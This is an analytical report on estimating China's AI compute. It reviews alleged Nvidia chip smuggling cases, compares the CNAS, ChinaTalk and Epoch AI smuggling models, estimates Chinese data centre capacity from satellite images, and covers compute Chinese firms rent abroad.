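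The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought, not just those that reached China. Prosecutors give a value for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

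Most of the trade came late. Company-1 brought Super Micro only $99.7 million in its 2024 financial year (Fortune, 2026), about 4% of the eventual total.

The indictment also shows that an inspection may prove little. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy Super Micro's own auditors. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, security cameras recorded Sun and a broker loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies.

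Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

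In another case, a guilty plea does help establish a quantity. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that prosecutors estimate only about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the plea agreement. Dividing the $50 million by that count gives about $28,000 per chip, a normal price for an H100.

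Some schemes moved few chips or none. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake property company in Tampa shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In a separate case, prosecutors accused three people of using false buyers in Thailand to place a $170 million order for 750 servers in October 2023, and of later trying to order 500 more. Both orders fell through. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, because a simple total of the sums in court documents would count the $170 million as smuggled.

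Prosecutors outside the United States have also brought cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, describes one in Singapore. Police there arrested three people suspected of lying about the final destination of $390 million worth of servers that went to Malaysia, and prosecutors charged them with fraud.

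### Megaspeed

The second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list, the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, has led to no charges. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Missing chips may not have gone to China. They could have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China. It believes most of them were Blackwells, so the whole batch would equal about 111,000 H100e.

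The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue, but no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

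The main entries on Epoch AI's list have very different legal backing:

| Case | H100e allegedly diverted or missing | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; one a fugitive when charged |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no reported charges |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Apparently the Singapore fraud case |
| Three brokers | 9,200 | Press reports only |
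| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
| Tampa property company | 126 | US charges |

The full list totals about 282,000 H100e, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of it. Hao Global, where a plea agreement supports the quantity itself, accounts for less than 1%.

### Chips on sale in China

Smuggled chips are also visible once they reach China. Selling them there is not illegal, so dealers advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

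Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 advertisements for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, those offering servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those offering cards about 400. If every advertiser held that much, the total would be about 98,000 chips. However, some advertisements were probably fake, and several could have offered the same stock. Large buyers probably deal with suppliers directly, so their purchases would not appear in such a search.

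The biggest reported sales came in 2025. After the United States stopped H20 exports that April, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in about three months. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. The B200 was the most popular chip and the easiest to find. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

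Adding these chips to the Super Micro total would probably count many of them twice. The $510 million of servers in the indictment went to China during the same three months, and the Financial Times named Super Micro's products as popular on the black market. Epoch AI says that black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. At that markup, those servers would have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion, which is close to the newspaper's total. The overlap can't be complete, because the newspaper also found machines from Dell and Asus.

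### Estimating from the number of sellers

Grunewald and Fist built the first of the three main models, which covers 2024. Most of it is one multiplication:

chips smuggled in a year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

The estimate assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, about half to about double the number in the Wall Street Journal's report, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Because the true values are uncertain, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values from each range and records the results.

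A hand calculation gives a similar answer. Using the geometric mean, which suits such lopsided ranges, the midpoints are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor. Multiplying these together, and then by 12 months, gives roughly 118,000 chips a year.

The range for monthly sales per vendor matters most, and it has weak support. Grunewald and Fist averaged the press reports and got about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month. They use that average as the bottom of their range because some single deals involved 2,000 to 4,800 chips and professional smugglers may avoid journalists. Their argument is reasonable, but this choice makes the midpoint almost eight times the average. If 75 vendors each sold 200 chips a year, the total would be only 15,000.

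The model also includes a different kind of smuggler, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia that buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assume one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The midpoints would add about 63,000 chips. They give a 75% chance that small sellers were the only major channel in 2024, a 20% chance that small sellers and bulk buyers both operated on a large scale, and a 5% chance that the whole approach is wrong. If the allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed are true, bulk buying became far more important in 2025.

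The model's median estimate is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from about 17,000 to more than 770,000. In October 2023, the same researchers estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their estimate grew elevenfold in less than two years, mainly because journalists had found more smuggling.

### Extending the estimate to 2025

ChinaTalk's estimate uses the CNAS median for 2024 and a new simulation for 2025. ChinaTalk counts the median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e because it assumes that smugglers mostly chose H100s and H200s. Epoch AI calculates that the CNAS model implies only 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips in the model are older A100s.

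ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e, which brings the total to 452,000. The 2025 median was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment, and that one case raised it by 30%. ChinaTalk warns that any new piece of evidence could change the result just as sharply.

The published range for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, is wider than the inputs justify. It was calculated by adding the lower ends of the two yearly ranges and adding the upper ends, which is correct only if the errors in the two yearly estimates are perfectly correlated. If they are even partly independent, the range should be narrower.

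### Epoch AI's two estimates

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the supply chain and the other on chips resold to buyers in China.

The diversion estimate starts from the list of cases. Epoch AI applies a separate range to the main cases, such as Megaspeed, and assumes the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that has appeared in a prosecution or press report. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

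The resale estimate follows the CNAS method and uses its ranges for 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, to fit what the Financial Times reported about Gate of the Era. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom journalists could find, and scales the result up to cover the rest. The median is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

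Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which would be below 615,000 because the lower estimate, from diversion, gets more weight. This happens because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates instead of their medians, and both estimates include a small chance of very large values. Suppose two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each has a median of 2, but their average has a median of 5, because five of the nine possible pairs include a 9.

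Averaging also narrows the interval. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for the diversion estimate and ten times for the resale estimate, but only 5.5 times for the combined estimate. A simulation that picked one estimate or the other each time would have kept most of the original width and put the median between 530,000 and 700,000. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow, unless the errors in the two estimates are independent.

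| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 140,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the gap between the two totals comes from different assumptions about chip type. Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher than that of the other two models combined when measured in chips, but 47% higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report both support the assumption that Blackwells made up a large share.

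### The detection rate

The diversion estimate depends more on the detection rate than on anything else. The calculation is simple:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ detection rate

If three-quarters of Company-1's servers reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases but none of Megaspeed's, the total would be about 135,000 H100e. This illustration uses round assumptions instead of Epoch AI's full simulation.

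| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Still undetected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350,000 | 1,215,000 |
| 25% | 540,000 | 405,000 |
| 60% | 225,000 | 90,000 |
| 80% | 169,000 | 34,000 |

The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. If half of Megaspeed's missing chips had also reached China, every total would rise by only about 40%.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also falsify business records. It also notes that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, even after the chips are gone. The Hao Global case is consistent with this, since the plea covers eight months of trade.

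Still, nobody has measured the rate for chips, and it could be higher or lower than the comparison suggests. Large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones, so investigators may have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers. But enforcement has been thin. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

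Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The choice of range makes little difference to the median but changes the lower end of the estimate. In the illustration, the lowest total is 169,000 with the 80% limit and 225,000 with the 60% limit.

### How far the models confirm each other

The three models share too many sources for their agreement to count as strong confirmation. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale estimate borrows the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales, which come from a few newspaper investigations. If the typical vendor sold 20 chips a month in 2024 instead of 130, all three models' estimates for that year would be too high. The Super Micro indictment raised both ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's diversion estimate.

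Epoch AI's two estimates are more independent of each other, because one rests mainly on an indictment and the Bloomberg investigation and the other on interviews with dealers. Five small sellers appear in the evidence for both estimates, but they account for only about 9,300 chips. The overlap between Super Micro's servers and the Financial Times report is a bigger problem.

The two median estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but this only mildly supports either one. Each estimate depends on an input that nobody has observed directly. The plausible detection rates span a factor of eight, and the range for sales per vendor spans a factor of almost 60. Other choices within those ranges would have put the medians far apart. A different kind of evidence would be more useful, but the unexplained gap in Malaysian trade statistics, for example, is too ambiguous to show which model is more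 accurate.

### Cases since April 2026

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. The indictment, described in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), alleges that he smuggled servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through other countries. He has not been convicted. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's estimate covers only 2024 and 2025, so it excludes the alleged 2023 shipments.

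At $25,000 per H100e, the price Epoch AI uses for the Singapore case, $300 million would buy servers totaling about 12,000 H100e. Counting only the 2024 shipments, the case would add at most about 4% to the list of alleged diversions.

Adding the 2024 shipments to the estimate of 660,000 would be a mistake, because that estimate already includes an allowance for undiscovered cases. Dividing the larger number of known arrivals by the same detection rate could also mislead. Even if all 12,000 chips had gone in 2024, known arrivals in the illustration above would rise only from 135,000 to 147,000. At a detection rate of 25%, the estimated total would grow from 540,000 to 588,000. But investigators may have found some of the smuggling already included in the 540,000, in which case the total stays the same and the detection rate rises to 27%.

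The long delay before the arrest suggests that investigators have yet to reveal many cases from 2024 and 2025. David Rybicki, who co-leads the white-collar defence and investigations practice at the law firm K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years. Analysts can therefore test the detection rate as new cases emerge. If investigators keep revealing cases from those years as large as Super Micro, the 10% end of the range will look more realistic. If the new cases are few and small, the rate was probably well above 25%. The one new case in seven months is worth at most 4% of the list, which points towards a higher rate, but seven months is too short to show much.

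An FBI official said that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government. A journalist who counts online shops would probably miss a supplier with such a customer. If such sales are common, Epoch AI's assumption that 82% of smuggled chips pass through visible dealers is too high, and its resale estimate is too low.

None of the three models covers smuggling in 2026. Malaysian customs seized two shipments of servers that year, but intercepted chips add nothing to China's stock, and the seizures don't show how many other shipments got through.

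## Satellite images of Chinese data centres

Large data centres shed their heat through equipment on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. If analysts know how much heat a building can shed, they can estimate how many AI chips it holds. This works whether the owner imported the chips lawfully, smuggled them or bought them from Huawei, because all of them give off heat. Epoch AI has used such images to estimate the compute at several large Chinese sites.

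### From cooling equipment to chips

Researchers usually start looking for a site in written sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searches of company announcements, news reports, social media and local government documents. These often give only a city or county, so researchers scan free, low-resolution images for newly cleared land and then buy sharper ones. In those they look for the large cooling units, rows of backup generators and grid substation of an AI data centre. In China the substation is often inside a building, though its cables are still visible. The main error at this stage is missing sites, because researchers probably won't find one that nobody has written about.

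Cooling equipment is the most useful feature because AI servers pack so much power into a small space. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, which takes images with pixels no more than about 30 centimetres wide. Epoch AI has compared the dimensions and capacities of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes:

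IT power = heat capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power available to a data centre's computers, excluding cooling. Dividing by the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

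The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses 1.74, a figure taken from an Nvidia server. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This inference works less well for a Chinese company, which may have bought smuggled chips or may be using a mixture of Nvidia's, Huawei's and its own. Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into H100e using their published specifications.

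### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye therefore left that zone out of their estimate, although it could still hold a few AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

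A finished building may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, gives the evidence for each one:

| Building | Evidence that it is running | Date | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Moving fans; vapour in a later image | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans; parked cars | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
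| 2 (West) | None yet | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |

A still satellite image can show that a fan is turning because the sensor records different colours at slightly different moments. The blades are in a different position for each colour, which leaves coloured ghost images around the fan. Vapour above a cooling tower suggests that water is evaporating inside to remove heat. In March 2026 there was vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Two months later, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

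Each building could have opened at any time between the previous image and the date given. Moving fans also don't prove that chips are installed, because engineers often test a new building's cooling with electric heaters before the servers arrive. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice that it had passed its completion filing around 23 September, and allowed three months for Huawei to install the servers.

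A running building may also be partly empty. Epoch AI multiplied the cooling-based figure by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. This reduces the 286 MW for all four buildings to about 216 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW. But the 76% covers the whole zone, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the three buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. If half were, they would have 112 MW and 53,000 H100e.

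Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chip models it had been selling four months earlier. The three running buildings would then hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible, but they used the same sales figures to decide which chips to assume, so the check is only partly independent.

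Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, which means much of the gap in compute comes from Huawei's chips doing less computation per watt.

The next building may not narrow that gap. Huawei reportedly plans to put 100,000 Ascend 950s in Building 6, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the campus would then have 351 MW of power, 63% more than with four buildings, but only 36% more compute.

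### Same power, different chips

Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has almost the same IT power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives 169 MW but only 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba filled it with H20s. With Horinger's mix of Ascends, the same power would support about 80,000 H100e.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Assumed chips | H100e | H100e per MW |
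|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | Recent Nvidia chips | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

The choice of chip, which a satellite image of the roof does not reveal, can therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of 2.5, compared with the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI usually expects from the cooling model. The range would be wider still if a Chinese company had filled a building like Zhangbei with smuggled Blackwells. At Colossus 2's ratio, 169 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, six times the published figure.

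The H20 is a reasonable but uncertain guess for the chip used at Zhangbei. The site would need about 213,000 H20s, one in seven of those ChinaTalk counts. Epoch AI estimates that half the site's capacity opened in January 2026, eight months after the United States stopped H20 exports, so Alibaba would have needed a stockpile. Alibaba could also have used its own chips, of which ChinaTalk counts 470,000. If the site runs inference, 213,000 H20s could match about 255,000 H100s, judging by memory speed.

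The evidence that Zhangbei is running is weaker than the evidence for Horinger. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger but only two of Zhangbei. The later Zhangbei image, from December 2025, shows snow in the fan openings of some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5. Warm air from running chillers would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that Buildings 4 to 6 were ready by 3 January, less than two weeks later, and including them adds 16,000 H100e to its estimate.

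Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by the Chinese data-centre operator VNET. Epoch AI dated each building's opening to three months after it looked finished, and there is no mention of moving fans or vapour in its log. It lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but labels both as speculative.

The assumption that the chips are 910Cs looks weaker here than at Horinger, because the estimate implies about 162,000 of them by December 2025, a quarter of ChinaTalk's count for the whole country. If ByteDance had installed H20s instead, the estimate would fall to about 42,000 H100e, using Zhangbei's ratio.

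Epoch AI credits Ulanqab with about a sixth more compute per megawatt than Horinger, even with the same chip, so the two estimates seem to assume different power per chip. Epoch AI also mentions no discount for empty racks at Ulanqab or Zhangbei. Applying Horinger's 76% to both would cut their estimates to about 93,000 and 24,000 H100e. These differences make a ranking of the three sites less reliable than it looks.

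### Why Chinese coverage is thin

Epoch AI's database started with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now covers 99 sites, still mostly American, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database probably covers a much smaller share of China's compute. Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab total 236,000 H100 equivalents, about 13% of the total from ChinaTalk's counts of lawfully imported, Chinese-made and smuggled chips.

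The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, does not provide a second count of Chinese data centres. The case studies in its report, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, are in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and the report uses Zhangbei only to show what a main building looks like. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

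Coverage is thin partly because many Chinese sites are small. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved most of the 39 data centres described in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The 39 sites would average about 3,000 chips each, which would need roughly 4 MW. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings or city centres and lack the features that analysts look for. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute.

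A developer can train a leading Chinese model at a small site. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that Kimi K3 was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, which would need about 4 to 6 MW. Moonshot could have put them in a small part of a shared building without changing the roof.

Analysts also have fewer documents for Chinese sites. American companies normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, the address and the owner. At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's cooling estimate almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Analysts have found some useful approvals and completion notices for Chinese sites, but seldom anything this detailed. Finding the right building can also be difficult. *Design Studio*, a student project that mapped data centres around Zhangjiakou, the city that administers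 Zhangbei, found blurred areas on Google's maps and Chinese databases that foreigners could not open.

### The gigawatt projects

DeepSeek plans a much larger site in Ulanqab. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Bloomberg report, says the company wants 1 GW there and hopes to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company yet operates a site nearly that big. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said in September that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs.

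By the ratios Epoch AI uses for Horinger's Building 6, those chips would provide about 78,000 H100e and need about 280 MW, just over a quarter of the gigawatt. They also equal half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which helps explain why the schedule depends on Huawei's output.

None of these reports gives an exact location, and analysts do not appear to have published any images that identify DeepSeek's buildings. The buildings will be hard to find because so many companies are building in the area. On 12 October, one development zone in Ulanqab had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 workers, according to 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). Five projects signed in August have a planned capacity of 6.3 GW, over 28 times the capacity Epoch AI estimates is running at VNET's campus.

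Analysts can still use satellite images to check DeepSeek's schedule. VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab took about a year from land clearing to operation, and a later group is taking about two years. For DeepSeek to open its own building by early 2028, workers should be clearing land by early 2027. However, DeepSeek also plans to rent capacity from other companies, and it could move into a building another company has already finished.

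Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has reported faster progress. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) describes construction as finished, and Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 37% on the news. But *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, says that Z.ai had installed at least 10,000 chips. At Horinger's power per chip, 10,000 chips would use about 15 MW, or 1.5% of 1 GW. Ten days later, Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek described Z.ai's project as still under way.

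At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, Z.ai's site would need about 665,000 chips to use a gigawatt of IT power, more than all the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the figure is about 475,000. Without a published location, outsiders can't check whether Z.ai has installed cooling for the full gigawatt or only for the first few buildings. After a broad search in the main Chinese hubs, Cottier and Bye named only VNET's Ulanqab campus and a Huawei site in Wuhu as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. This is consistent with Z.ai's site being mostly empty, though they could also have missed it.

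"In operation" can be just as misleading as "completed". In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls it China's largest AI computing park, but Cottier and Bye did not name it among Horinger's rivals three months later. The 2 GW is the plan for the whole campus, so a small first phase would explain both the Global Times description and the omission.

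### Who uses the chips

Even a perfect count of the chips at a site would not show which company uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at 15%, but cautions that many of the systems can be used remotely through cloud services. At Ulanqab, VNET owns the buildings and ByteDance may own the chips, which it could rent to other developers. Images of the campus are therefore better evidence of how many chips are in China than of how many any one company controls.

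Satellite images don't show whether a data centre is used for training or inference, because both produce heat. Companies' descriptions are more useful. Huawei describes the servers at Horinger as suitable for both, while VNET says its Ulanqab campus handles training. TechNode reports that DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Ascend chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

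## Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Searching China for data centres misses the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this compute at about 1.03 million H100e, more than it counts from Chinese chipmakers, lawful imports or smuggling. It is also the least certain part of ChinaTalk's total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

### Why these chips are hard to count

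Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted Nvidia chips abroad without breaking US law. The main condition was that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, as Grunewald explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Legal rentals produce no indictments or guilty pleas, which are the best evidence on smuggling. The chips never enter China, so Chinese customs records don't include them. Cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish their nationalities.

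Even a customer's name may not reveal its nationality. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents chips from the British cloud company Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share offering, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would therefore produce useful data only if it also required them to trace each customer to its ultimate parent.

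Chinese companies own some of the chips they use abroad. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries have required a licence since November 2023. But Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while officials were not enforcing the requirement. A search for rental contracts would miss these chips. ChinaTalk's estimate covers clusters that Chinese companies built abroad as well as cloud contracts, so it probably includes some owned chips.

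### Counting known clusters

ChinaTalk uses a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for smuggling. It gives a range for each known project in Southeast Asia, including those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The range is narrower where the number of chips is confirmed, as it is for the Chinese start-up INF Tech. ChinaTalk adds ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. It then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered use.

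The multiplier accounts for undetected compute, as the detection rate does in smuggling estimates. There is even less evidence for choosing its value, because renting was mostly legal and no record of past cases shows how often it goes unnoticed. If the known clusters came to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000, and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million.

Few of the known deals come with a number of chips. The table converts four that do, at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

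| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | 5,000 |

Together they make up about 14% of ChinaTalk's median. Both Nscale deals came to light after ChinaTalk published its estimate, but adding them to the 1.03 million would count them twice, because the multiplier already allows for undiscovered deals.

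The value of a contract gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent's deal with the Japanese company was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. Nscale has about $3 billion of deals with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. At $80,000 each, that would rent 37,500 chips, compared with about 8,000 in the two Nscale deals in the table. Nscale may have other large Chinese contracts, or the two in the table may run for longer than Tencent's. A total of $80,000 per chip works out to about $1.80 an hour over a five-year contract and $4.60 over a two-year one.

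### ByteDance in Malaysia

The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs and ByteDance uses. Oracle does not disclose how much of its capacity there serves ByteDance. At Epoch AI's ratio of compute to power for Colossus 2, each 100 MW of IT power would provide about 118,000 H100e, though older chips would provide less. If ByteDance had 300 MW, the site would account for about a third of ChinaTalk's median. Satellite images could help establish how much power the buildings have, but not how Oracle divides it among customers.

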